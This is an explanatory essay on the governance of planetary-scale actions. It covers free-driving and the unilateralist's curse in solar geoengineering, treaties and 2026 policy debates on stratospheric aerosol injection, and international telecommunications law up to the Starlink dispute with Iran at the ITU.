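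The teams trying to pay the free driver faced a free-rider problem. Bringing the total down from 10 to 6 was worth 40 tokens to each of the other four teams, while the two highest teams needed at least 64 between them. No single team would gain enough to cover that, but any two would, so each had reason to wait for the others. Many offers were too low to be worth accepting or higher than made sense for the team offering. Even with the standard offers, teams completed payments only 28 per cent of the time in groups of six, compared with 48 per cent in pairs. Narrowing the choice of offers seems to have helped more than forming the teams into blocs, a finding that may be useful to people who draft treaties.

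*Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test at the University of Wyoming with 192 students, who played as individuals in groups of three and met different partners each round. Some versions gave players unequal numbers of tokens, and in one the highest contribution alone set the level, as in Barrett's single best effort. Production was too high in every version, though slightly less so when players had unequal funds or when only the highest contribution counted. The players who were predicted to do all the producing usually produced less than theory predicted, and the others, who were predicted to produce nothing, usually produced some. Free driving therefore seems to be a real tendency, although people follow it less fully than the countries in the model do.

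Neither game let players reduce emissions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) report in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* on a newer experiment that did. Players generally cut emissions more when solar geoengineering was available, contrary to the common fear that it would distract them from doing so. However, they cut less as the technology became more effective and its results more certain. Players it would harm cut more, presumably to leave less reason to use it, and those who stood to gain the most tended to cut less.

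### The unilateralist's curse

Free drivers get what they want at other people's expense, but one actor can also do harm when everyone wants the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine twenty countries that could each cool the earth and that all care only about the common good. Nineteen judge that the cooling would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

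If the step really is harmful and each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 15 actors and a 5 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic judgment decides, and the most optimistic of many judgments is usually too optimistic. Auctions have a similar effect, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the winner as having paid more than any other bidder thought the item was worth.

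Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became the country's most hated pest.

Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because one member's misjudgment can block a good measure. If each of 15 council members has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good measure, the chance that at least one blocks it is 54 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues mention the veto in the United Nations Security Council, though they recognise that many vetoes reflect national interest rather than misjudgment. A majority vote guards fairly well against both harmful action and wrongful blocking, since it follows the middle opinion.

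Where actors cannot vote, they can discuss their evidence, or each can set a higher bar for acting alone. In one version of the model, the typical error in judging a project's value is as large as the typical difference in value between projects. A lone actor should then go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are four actors, each should wait until its estimate exceeds zero by the size of the typical error, even without knowing the others' estimates. In 1974, American microbiologists instead suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until they could meet and agree on safety rules. They met at Asilomar in California the next February.

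These remedies address mistakes. They would do little about the free driver in the five-country example, because the country that wants 2 degrees is not mistaken, and seeing all the evidence would only confirm that cooling suits it. A real dispute over cooling would probably involve both honest disagreement and conflicting interests, and each government would have reason to present its interests as honest disagreement.

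### How often a single actor would really go ahead

Many good things have come from people who acted against the general opinion. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own advice to conform, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone may have brought them closer to the right amount of deference. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses their concession to argue against conforming. Their replies could explain why the record looks good, but that record gives little guidance on planetary effects, where the worst mistakes may be far larger than Thomas Austin's release of rabbits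 in Australia.

The 54 per cent figure also assumes 15 independent actors, but few governments could keep a fleet of high-altitude aircraft flying for years. With three capable actors the chance falls to about 14 per cent. It falls further if they rely on the same scientists, because their errors will then tend to coincide, although a shared error would mislead all of them at once. A government that sees every other capable government holding back also has a reason to doubt its own judgment. But the formula applies to each decision, so three governments that each reconsider every few years may eventually have something like 15 chances to get it wrong.

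Other states can also pressure a government that intends to go ahead. Heyen and Tavoni describe a model in which two countries can use military force over the climate. Even in that model, patient countries can maintain a cooperative level of cooling if each punishes the other's breaches and then resumes cooperation. This is harder when neither can tell cheating from unusual weather. In another model, the two countries that want the least cooling accept temporary losses to form a majority and shut out the free driver.

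It takes time to stop another state through pressure or payment. Cooling the planet with airborne particles allows plenty of time, because the particles fall out of the air and must be replaced. Other governments can detect the flights and complain, offer money or make threats while the effect is still small. A gene drive or a mirror bacterium would need only one release, possibly from a laboratory whose work no foreign government had noticed, and any offer made afterward would come too late to prevent it.

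## Cooling the planet on purpose: who may decide

A government that wanted to stop another from cooling the planet would need a rule or a body to appeal to. No treaty yet specifies who may cool the planet, by how much or for how long, although scientists have discussed reflecting sunlight since the 1960s and diplomats have argued about it for more than fifteen years.

### How it would work, and what it would cost

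The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would climb to about 20 kilometres, above the weather, and release sulphur dioxide. Over a few weeks the gas would turn into droplets of sulphuric acid less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which scatter a little sunlight back into space. Stratospheric air rises over the tropics and drifts towards the poles, so flights from a few bases on either side of the equator could spread the droplets over the whole globe.

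Volcanic eruptions have also cooled the planet. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in June 1991, and the next year the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler. People also cool the planet by accident, as sulphur from burning fuel offsets an estimated half a degree of warming, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with Dakota Gruener of the research group Reflective. Sulphur lasts far longer in the stratosphere, so a much smaller amount would have the same effect there. A degree of cooling might take about ten million tonnes a year, perhaps a seventh of what people already emit. This figure is uncertain because researchers still disagree by a factor of two on basic aerosol physics.

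In 2020 Wake Smith, a former aviation executive who lectures at Yale, put the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. That is more than Weitzman's figure, but about twenty governments spend more on their armed forces. Smith's estimate covers the aircraft and the sulphur, but not any harm to farmers or compensation for it.

His estimate also assumes a new type of aircraft, because existing ones cannot lift heavy loads to 20 kilometres. Building a fleet would give other governments years of warning, but they might get less if existing airliners could be adapted. Alistair Duffey and colleagues found in a 2025 modelling study that adapted airliners could release the gas at 13 kilometres, which is high enough to reach the stratosphere nearer the poles, though the cooling would then need about three times as much sulphur.

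### Uneven effects

The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's national academy of science, finds robust evidence that globally coordinated spraying could lower the average temperature and so reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. "Globally coordinated" means that governments agree widely, spray in both hemispheres and continue for decades or even centuries. Spraying only near the equator or in only one hemisphere could disturb tropical rain. The evidence for these benefits therefore applies to a world in which governments already cooperate on this scale.

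Even well-planned cooling would not simply reverse the effects of carbon dioxide. The gas would stay in the air and keep making the oceans more acidic. Average rainfall would be lower than if emissions cuts had produced the same temperature, because weaker sunlight evaporates less water while the extra carbon dioxide still warms the air above. Sulphate particles would also slow the recovery of the ozone layer. Climate models disagree on whether rainfall in some regions would rise or fall, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles on the politics of climate intervention.

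It would take a long time to find out which models were right. The Royal Society thinks it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperature with confidence, because the climate varies so much naturally. A government that sprayed to relieve its heatwaves could not soon prove that it had succeeded, nor could a Sahelian state soon prove who had caused its drought. Governments would have to make decisions without that proof, and would probably make accusations without it too.

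### Why stopping suddenly is dangerous

If the flights stopped, the particles would fall out of the air within a couple of years. The Royal Society expects the climate would return to roughly its unsprayed state in one to two decades. The world would end up no hotter than without spraying, but it would warm much faster. It now warms by about a quarter of a degree a decade. If spraying had been offsetting one degree of warming, and that degree came back in ten years on top of the usual trend, the world would warm about five times as fast as it does today. Forests and coral reefs could not adapt at that speed.

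Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that such a shock is less likely than it sounds, because a pause of a few months would do little harm and several countries could keep spare aircraft and take over from one that failed. Their argument is strong for an accident or an attack on an airfield, but weaker for a world war or a dispute about the spraying itself. It also depends on several states being able to cool the planet, which makes it more likely that one of them will go further than the others want.

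### The 1977 convention against hostile use

The treaty that deals most directly with deliberate changes to the environment followed American cloud seeding in the Vietnam War. Between 1967 and 1972, aircraft flew about 2,600 missions, mostly over Laos, to try to lengthen the rainy season and wash out supply trails. Senator Claiborne Pell then pressed for a ban, and in 1974 Pentagon officials described the flights to his subcommittee. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties in 1975. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in December 1976, and states began signing it in May 1977.

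Members of the Environmental Modification Convention promise not to make "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that manipulate natural processes if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and injure another member. The negotiators recorded that "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious or significant harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets. Effects need to meet only one of these thresholds. A local rainmaking operation might meet none of them, but stratospheric spraying would meet the first two within its first year.

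The threshold would therefore not protect a government that sprayed with hostile intent, but the convention expressly leaves peaceful uses alone. AIP describes how Soviet engineers speculated around 1956 about damming the Bering Strait and pumping Arctic water into the Pacific, which would draw warm water up from the Atlantic, melt the ice and open the ocean to ships. The meteorologist O. A. Drozdov checked old weather records and found serious changes in rainfall around the Arctic in years with less ice. A state that built such a dam today to help shipping would not break the convention, because its purpose would be peaceful. A state that sprayed to save people from heat could also claim a peaceful purpose, however badly the rains failed elsewhere.

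A member of the convention that suspects hostile use can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. No member has ever complained. Fewer than eighty states have joined, and France has not. The convention would make it harder for a government to openly threaten its neighbours with harmful weather, but it does not resolve disputes between governments that both mean well.

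### The 2010 decision on biodiversity

In October 2010, at a meeting in Nagoya, Japan, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis to justify it and governments had properly considered the risks. They exempted small studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers assessed the effects beforehand.

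The paragraph on geoengineering belongs to a list of guidance that the meeting *invited* governments to *consider*, according to their national circumstances and priorities. A government that ignored it would break no legal obligation. Even so, opponents of geoengineering often describe the decision as a ban, as Roguski does in *Nearly Every Nation on Earth Agreed to a Moratorium on Geoengineering*.

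The decision also does not settle whether a "controlled setting" has to be a laboratory, or whether a balloon that releases a kilogram of particles would qualify. It does not specify who judges when the science has become adequate. It has little influence over the United States, which is not a party to the convention. American officials criticised the 2010 decision at the time because they thought it would hold back research.

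Even so, the decision has had some influence. Nearly every government accepted it, members have reaffirmed it since, and officials who want to refuse a project can point to it. A treaty with penalties might have had far fewer members.

### Two failures in Nairobi

Governments have twice tried to take up the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every member of the United Nations. In March 2019 Switzerland and several partners, including Mexico, Senegal and New Zealand, asked only for a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report assessing the technologies and the options for governing them. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the draft resolution, other delegations wanted stronger language on precaution, and Switzerland withdrew it.

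Switzerland tried again in February 2024, proposing a group of experts. By then the opposition came from two directions. African governments and others, including Mexico and Vanuatu, wanted the assembly to move towards a ban, and some feared that another expert group would make the technology look respectable. Roguski blames the United States for blocking anything stricter. But a proposal only to study the subject could not satisfy governments that already saw study as a first step towards use. Switzerland withdrew this draft too.

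No government proposed a draft at the next assembly, in December 2025. The assembly usually works by consensus, so a few determined delegations can block a text, and after two failures no government seems to have thought a third attempt worthwhile.

### The year 2026

Governments and international officials have set out their positions more firmly this year, without agreeing on new rules. On 21 April, EU foreign ministers called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering. The Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026) describe it as a significant risk to the climate, the environment, security and geopolitics. The ministers did not ask for an end to research, and said that the EU would keep discussing how to govern it. Council conclusions are policy statements, so they do not bind airlines or laboratories.

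On 12 May UNEP published a working paper on solar geoengineering. According to its summary, which de Richter (2026) copied into a discussion group post titled *UNEP: Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification*, UNEP rejects the technology as a viable response to climate change on present knowledge. UNEP finds that the models rely heavily on idealised assumptions and cannot yet predict real outcomes well. It also wants any research to be limited and under global oversight.

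Both sides drew support from the paper. David Hawkins, replying in the same discussion group, stressed that UNEP saw value in research and risks in doing without it. In *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, the French version of a statement by a campaigner at the Center for International Environmental Law, Church (2026) complains that UNEP should have drawn the opposite conclusion from its own evidence, because more research could make the technology seem normal.

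Funders worldwide spent about $340 million on solar radiation modification research between 2007 and 2025, roughly half of it public money, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research* (July 2026), from the British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). In 2025 alone, companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million. The British government says that it does not favour deployment and has no plans for it, while its research agency ARIA is paying for five small outdoor experiments. POST's contributors worried that no dedicated, binding international framework covers such research.

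### A company and its customers

One company may account for most of that private money. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (October'2025)* (2025) reports that Stardust, a start-up with American and Israeli roots, raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million. It planned to begin controlled outdoor experiments as early as April 2026 and to build a working system by 2030. In May it published preprints on its particles, which are tiny, surface-treated spheres of amorphous silica. Another version has a calcium carbonate core. *The world this wiki* reports that Stardust presents itself as an "end-to-end" supplier to governments, and that its first $15 million came through a security-linked investment firm.

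A supplier that sells only to governments leaves them to decide whether to use its product. But it could also let more governments use it, including some that could never have developed the particles themselves. The company's investors earn nothing if governments decide against the technology, so they have a reason to hope for one outcome of a debate that is supposed to be open. Supporters can reply that private money paid for work that public funders had been too cautious to support, and that outside scientists can now examine the particles.

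A much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, has already tested what national law can do. In 2022 it launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without consulting the government or local people, and it sold "cooling credits" from the launches. Foreign Policy's *Solar Geoengineering Is Coming. It's Time to Regulate It* (2023) reports that Mexico announced it would block such activities and that the company carried on from the United States. The amounts of sulphur dioxide were too small to affect the climate. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the launches.

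Several American states have banned the practice. Tennessee did so in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Offenders in Florida can face up to five years in prison. Some of the support came from people who falsely believe that the trails behind ordinary airliners are secret spraying. Tennessee's legislators can forbid launches from their state, but particles released over the Pacific would still drift over Nashville.

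### The case for an agreement never to use it

In January 2022 Frank Biermann of Utrecht University, Aarti Gupta of Wageningen University and colleagues launched an appeal for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents. More than 600 academics now support this position, according to *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), the campaign's reply to UNEP.

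Its supporters' strongest argument is political. A fair decision to cool the planet would need a body that gave poor countries a real say, that powerful countries obeyed, and that lasted as long as the spraying did. They do not believe governments can create such a body. Church also points out that the technology could not be fully tested before it was deployed, because only long use on a large scale would reveal its effects.

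African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023 and have repeated the demand since. Church also sees growing support among Pacific island states, which is striking because few countries have more to lose from rising seas. Both groups contributed very little to global warming. They would be asked to trust the countries that caused it to manage the remedy well, and they have no means of stopping those countries if they manage it badly.

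A ban on using sulphate particles to cool the planet would be fairly easy to monitor, because nobody could hide years of flights. Von Neumann thought that a ban on a useful technology would fail because whoever broke it would gain, but that objection is weaker here than for most technologies. A ban on developing the technology would be much harder to monitor, because scientists study sulphate particles with the same models they use for volcanoes and ordinary climate change.

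The more serious difficulty is who would join an agreement not to spray. The United States, China, India and Russia have not endorsed the idea. An agreement among countries that would never have sprayed might still make the practice less respectable, as earlier campaigns did for landmines. But the agreement would be hardest to keep after a heatwave that killed hundreds of thousands of people, when a government might think it had no right to honor its promise.

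### The case for research under rules

David Keith, a physicist at the University of Chicago, told a New York panel in September that a quarter of a century of work on solar geoengineering had turned up no "showstoppers" (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). He argued that scientists had every incentive to find large new risks but had found few. He thinks the harms look small compared with the benefits on present evidence. He limited this claim to modest cooling that is balanced between the hemispheres, and he acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance.

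Anthony Harding, Keith and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one degree of cooling could prevent more than 400,000 deaths from heat and cold a year by the end of the century, about thirteen times the number that the particles would cause through air pollution and ozone loss. Most of the lives saved would be in hot, poor countries. They assumed that temperatures would respond as models predict, and they did not count deaths from failed harvests. If their estimate is roughly right, a permanent ban would mean many more deaths in some of the countries whose governments want one.

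Keith wants trusted assessments of the existing science more than new science, while Reflective, Gruener's group, maps the gaps that new work could fill. Both kinds of work would help a government that had to respond to someone else's spraying. Without independent knowledge, a country whose rains failed would have to rely on evidence from the state it blamed.

The dispute is partly about how much researchers could learn from experiments. POST describes small outdoor releases as a kilogram to a tonne and intermediate ones as up to 1,000 tonnes, which is still only about a ten-thousandth of what a degree of cooling might need each year. An experiment of that size could show how particles form and clump together, which would help with the disagreement over aerosol physics, but it could not show how the monsoon would change. UNEP's doubts about the models would therefore remain even after a long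 programme of small experiments.

Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, argues that communities around the world deserve inclusive and accountable oversight of the research itself. Researchers and their funders mostly write their own rules. ARIA, for example, plans its outdoor projects under internal arrangements. Opponents can still stop a project without any formal power to do so. Keith helped plan a Harvard experiment that was due to begin in 2021 with a particle-free balloon flight in northern Sweden. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. The Swedish operator cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

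Rules of this kind would govern only the research, so even if scientists followed all of them, a government could still use the results to begin spraying.

### The case for a national capability

A government may also want to be able to cool the planet because others might do it first. A state that understands the technology can detect a rival's flights, judge how they affect its own weather, and negotiate over the temperature from a stronger position. It could also respond to a sudden change in climate without waiting for permission. Even a state that never wanted to spray could value being able to monitor others. Since 2020, the United States has funded balloon and aircraft measurements of the stratosphere, which would help reveal unusual particles.

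Governments rarely make this case in public, but Lazard's collection finds that states and companies increasingly seem to be looking for a strategic edge. POST notes that some major powers see the research as a matter of national security and others as a disruptive tool. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, observes in *Solar Geoengineering* that nothing is stopping any country from acting alone. That is close to true in practice, though in law the no-harm rule would still oblige the country to study the effects and consult others.

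Herz's security dilemma applies to this argument. A government that builds aircraft and stocks particles only as insurance gives its rivals a reason to do the same or to prepare countermeasures. Parker and colleagues (2018) think in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* that threatening to undo the cooling might deter a state from acting alone, but might also destabilise relations between states. A programme begun as insurance could then make the emergency it was meant for more likely.

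Researchers have begun to simulate these quarrels. The exercises usually look for arrangements that would avert a crisis, yet many still foresee tension, disinformation and possibly war. *Exploring failure and frustration* (BISA, 2026), a session description from an international relations conference, presents a series of workshops that instead start from far-from-ideal conditions and study how people make decisions in them. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) makes the general case for such work. Role-playing can expose plans that depend on everyone behaving well, though it cannot show what a real cabinet would do.

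### What a government can refuse and what it can promise

National and regional institutions are nearly sufficient to prevent solar geoengineering, provided that the few governments capable of a large-scale programme agree to block it. The aircraft need runways, and every runway is in some country or on some country's ship. Each government would only have to control its own airfields and companies, as governments routinely do. Mexico and Tennessee have already moved to ban the practice within their own borders.

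Using it well would require much more of governments. They would have to choose a temperature for people who had never elected them, compensate those who lost out, and keep paying for generations. A state can begin the cooling alone, but its government cannot bind later ones to continue. A century of spraying would span twenty-five American presidential terms, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice in the past six years.

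Treaties are the usual answer to this, and they depend on states accepting responsibility for what they do to others. Young (2024), in *Who Can Govern from a House on Fire?*, argues that plans to govern solar geoengineering assume an international order in which states do so, even though that order is breaking down. If so, the arrangements that the Royal Society's favourable results depend on are becoming less likely as the world gets hotter, and a government desperate enough to act may be able to cool the planet without them.

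## Worldwide communications and national control

Governments have agreed since 1865 on how to send messages across borders, though they cannot agree on who may cool the planet. Radio and internet signals have planetary effects because they can reach the whole planet, and a country can block this kind of effect within its own borders more easily than any other. For more than a century, control at home and cooperation abroad were enough to manage these signals, but satellite internet is now testing that arrangement.

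### A union for the telegraph

In the early 1850s a telegram between countries often stopped at the border, where a clerk wrote it out and handed it to a colleague from the other country, who sent it on at a different price. In May 1865 twenty European governments signed a convention in Paris that created the International Telegraph Union. They chose the Morse apparatus for their international lines, agreed on common tariffs and gave everybody the right to send telegrams abroad.

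They also kept the power to stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws or morals, and to suspend the service altogether. The union's constitution still contains both powers. A government that cuts its international connections today is using a right that other members have recognised for 160 years, although it is supposed to notify them.

Radio gave states another reason to cooperate. In 1902 a Marconi company station refused to handle messages from a German liner carrying the emperor's brother, because the ship used a rival's equipment. Germany called a conference, and in 1906 governments agreed that coastal stations must accept messages from any ship. In 1927 they divided the radio frequencies among uses such as broadcasting and shipping. In 1932 they combined the telegraph and radio agreements under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU),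 now a United Nations agency.

Countries can agree on radio frequencies more easily than on emissions. Suppose two neighbouring countries each want a radio station and two frequencies are free. If both choose the same one, listeners on both sides of the border hear noise. If they choose different ones, both stations come through clearly. Nobody needs to enforce the agreement, because a country that switched to its neighbour's frequency would spoil its own broadcasts too.

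This works less well when the interference mostly runs one way. Italian FM stations have interfered with stations in neighbouring countries for years, presumably without much trouble for Italian listeners. The disputes go to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, whose twelve elected specialists apply the treaty on radio. In July the Board said it was deeply disappointed by Italy's lack of progress, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), but it could only urge Italy again to switch off the stations responsible.

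### Television from space

By the late 1960s engineers expected satellites would soon broadcast directly to homes. Until then, a government could control foreign television through the ground stations that received it. In August 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would have required the receiving state's express consent for such broadcasts. The draft also allowed a state to act in outer space against illegal broadcasts.

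The United States answered that people have a right to information regardless of frontiers, a principle in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In November 1972 the General Assembly nevertheless voted 102 to 1, with the United States opposed, to work out principles for satellite broadcasting. Like the Soviet Union, many poor countries wanted broadcasts to require the receiving country's consent, because they feared that American commercial programmes would swamp their own. Canada, which already received a great deal of American television, joined Sweden in seeking a compromise.

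The UN's space committee worked by consensus and failed to agree for ten years. In December 1982 the states that wanted broadcasts to require the receiving country's consent took their text to the General Assembly, which adopted it as resolution 37/92 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. Under the resolution, a state that plans a satellite television service for another country should notify that country, consult it if asked, and start the service only on the basis of agreements or arrangements. The resolution is not binding, and most of the countries that could have launched such a service, including the United States, Japan and Britain, voted against it, as did Norway.

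Treaty rules drawn up by radio engineers had meanwhile given governments much of the control over satellite broadcasts that diplomats had been unable to secure. An ITU conference in 1971 required states to use all available technical means to keep satellite broadcasts off other countries' territory unless those countries had agreed to receive them. In 1977 another conference allotted channels and orbital positions to the countries of Europe, Africa and Asia, with beams shaped to fit each territory.

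The plan failed mostly because of commerce. Companies had launched satellites to feed cable networks, and in time the signals became strong enough, and dishes cheap enough, for households to receive the broadcasts directly. In 1993 Rupert Murdoch, who had just bought the Asian satellite broadcaster Star TV, called satellite television a threat to totalitarian regimes everywhere. China soon restricted private dishes, and in 1994 Star dropped the BBC's news channel from its broadcasts to China. Iran banned dishes in 1995, but millions of Iranians kept them, and because a dish only receives signals, the police had to find them by sight.

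### Can territorial law govern a network?

When the internet became popular, some American lawyers thought it would make territorial control impossible. Johnson and Post argued in *Law And Borders* (1996) that the global network breaks the link between place and law in four ways. Governments lose the power to control what people do online, because the traffic is too large to inspect and a determined user can make a connection seem to come from elsewhere. The effects of a website are not concentrated near it, so a site in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a site in Belgium does. No local population has a better claim than any other to make rules for something open to everyone. Users cross no visible border that would tell them which law applies.

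On legitimacy, Johnson and Post responded to Minnesota's attorney general, who had claimed the right to regulate a foreign gambling site because people in Minnesota could reach it. If that is a good reason, they argued, Singapore and Iraq may regulate American sites too, and everything on the web is subject to every country's law. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, where users and system operators would make the rules. Governments would defer to those rules, as they do to the rules of churches and stock exchanges, unless they affected the vital interests of outsiders.

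Goldsmith (1998) answered in *Against Cyberanarchy* that people at both ends of an online transaction are still in real places, and that a government has a legitimate interest in regulating transactions that cause harm in its territory. Such rules often affect people abroad. In 1993 the United States Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers who had done nothing illegal in England, and Goldsmith saw no reason to treat websites differently.

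He also pointed out that a government can pass a law for the whole world but can enforce it only if the offender or their assets are on its territory, or if another country is willing to enforce a judgment or extradite the offender. A Seattle bookseller with no presence in Singapore therefore has little to fear from Singapore's obscenity laws, so most websites are not in practice subject to every country's laws at once.

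Goldsmith argued that the same limit does not let people escape regulation simply by moving abroad, because governments can still act against whatever remains at home, such as users, internet providers, equipment and the companies that process payments. This makes forbidden material more expensive or harder to get, and he thought regulation could be effective without being perfect. He accepted that users could make their own rules for many purposes, such as choosing which law governs a contract. But those rules cannot bind people who have not agreed to them, such as an author whose book is copied or a person defamed in a chat room.

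In defending territorial law, Goldsmith argued only that national regulation is feasible and legitimate as a matter of jurisdiction. He expressly left aside whether particular rules are good or violate human rights, so his argument can be used to defend a state's jurisdiction to censor as well as its jurisdiction to protect consumers.

### Yahoo in Paris, and China's filters

In April 2000 two French groups, a league against racism and a union of Jewish students, sued the American company Yahoo because French users could see Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Displaying such items for sale was illegal in France but legal in the United States, where Yahoo hosted the site. In May the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered the company to block access to the auctions from France. Yahoo replied that this was technically impossible.

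Gomez consulted three experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their network addresses, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked users to state their nationality. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. In January 2001 the company banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, though it denied that the ruling was the reason.

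The experts' report and Yahoo's French subsidiary, which was within the court's reach, both support Goldsmith on feasibility. But if the ruling did influence the company, a French judge changed what Americans could buy, which is the spillover that worried Johnson and Post. Goldsmith would call that an ordinary drawback of having many legal systems. Such spillover has since become easier to avoid, because companies are much better at locating users and can block something in one country while leaving it up in another. An American court held in 2001 that the French order was unenforceable in the United States, but in 2006 an appeal court dismissed the case without settling the free speech question.

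Johnson and Post predicted that national filtering would be futile, at least in countries that hoped to take part in world trade. China sends its international traffic through a few state-controlled gateways, where equipment blocks addresses, misdirects requests for banned sites and breaks off suspicious connections. The government also holds domestic companies responsible for what their users post. China became the world's largest exporter in 2009 with this system in place.

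Johnson and Post were right that people could evade filters by making their connections appear to come from another country. Many Chinese people do, but most don't take the trouble. Yuyu Chen and David Yang reported in 2019 that nearly half of the Beijing students they offered a free tool for getting past the filters never activated it. Filtering can work without stopping the people most determined to get round it.

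### How a Starlink terminal gets round the gateways

Filters work because most traffic must pass through cables and gateways that the state controls. Starlink, a satellite service of the American company SpaceX, bypasses those cables and gateways. Tirone (2026) reports in *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* that it had about 9,600 satellites in February. The satellites fly about 550 kilometres up and circle the earth in about an hour and a half, so each is overhead for only a few minutes.

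The user's terminal is a flat antenna that fits in a backpack. It gets its position and the exact time from GPS, points its beam electronically at a passing satellite, and switches to the next one as the first moves away. The satellite sends the data down to a ground station, or passes it by laser to other satellites until one is above a suitable station. A message from Tehran can first reach the ground in another country, so the terminal is the only part of the system that has to be in Iran.

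Unlike a television dish, the terminal also transmits, so Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, the ITU's binding treaty, requires a licence from the government of the country where it operates. Under the ITU's Resolution 22, the government that registered a satellite network with the ITU, called the notifying administration, should limit terminals in each country to those the country has authorised, as far as practicable. If unauthorised terminals operate there, the country should do what it can to stop them, and the notifying administration should cooperate to the maximum extent possible. Norway was the notifying administration for Starlink, with the United States named as an associate.

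### Iran's complaint

Rennó Nunes and Teixeira (2025), in *Global Fight Over Who Governs Communications Satellites Heats Up*, date the dispute to September 2022, when Iranian authorities detected smuggled terminals just after large protests began over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody. Iran complained to the American communications regulator and the UN Security Council, without result, and then took the matter to the Radio Regulations Board.

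ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* collects the Board's decisions, which begin in March 2023. Iran sent measurements showing that a terminal could connect from its territory, and said that the users had subscribed with addresses abroad. By the end of 2023 the Board had concluded that the transmissions broke the rules and had asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately. The Board did not consider it enough that SpaceX's terms of service already forbade such use.

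The dispute was over who had to locate the terminals. Norway and the United States answered that no operator could practicably check where every terminal was. Starlink had disabled the ones that Iran identified but left the others running. Iran said that it could not find them all, because terminals are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous.

The Board decided that an operator need not track every terminal in advance. But once a government reports unauthorised transmissions from its territory, the operator must act, even if the government cannot say where the terminals are. The Board also noted that terminals in Iran had shown users a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that the system already had the terminals' locations.

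In 2025 the Board conceded that Resolution 22 only implied a duty to locate terminals and switch them off remotely. Norway said it would not force its operator to do this without an explicit rule. The Board's reading makes better sense of the resolution, because otherwise the operator would have no duty until the host country had found the terminals itself. But Norway was right that governments had never clearly agreed to this, and an implied duty is a weak basis for ordering a company to disconnect tens of thousands of people.

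Later events contradicted the claim that this was impracticable. In late 2025 Starlink disabled more than 2,500 terminals in Myanmar that criminal gangs had been using for online fraud. van der Geest (2026), in *What Iran’s Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*, notes that Myanmar's government had neither asked for this nor supplied any locations. Early in February 2026 SpaceX cut off all unregistered terminals that Russian troops were using in Ukraine, badly disrupting their communications, according to Zbruč's *Іран та Росія поскаржилися на SpaceX через використання Starlink* (2026). A European competitor, OneWeb, had already shown at ITU meetings how easily it could disconnect unauthorised users.

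In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was not complying with its obligations and that the operator could locate terminals and disable them remotely. It also noted that the United States was the notifying administration for some of the satellites that support Starlink. That role carries obligations under the treaty, whereas the Board had concluded a few months earlier that an administration that was only an associate had none. The American government replied that the Board was exceeding its mandate.

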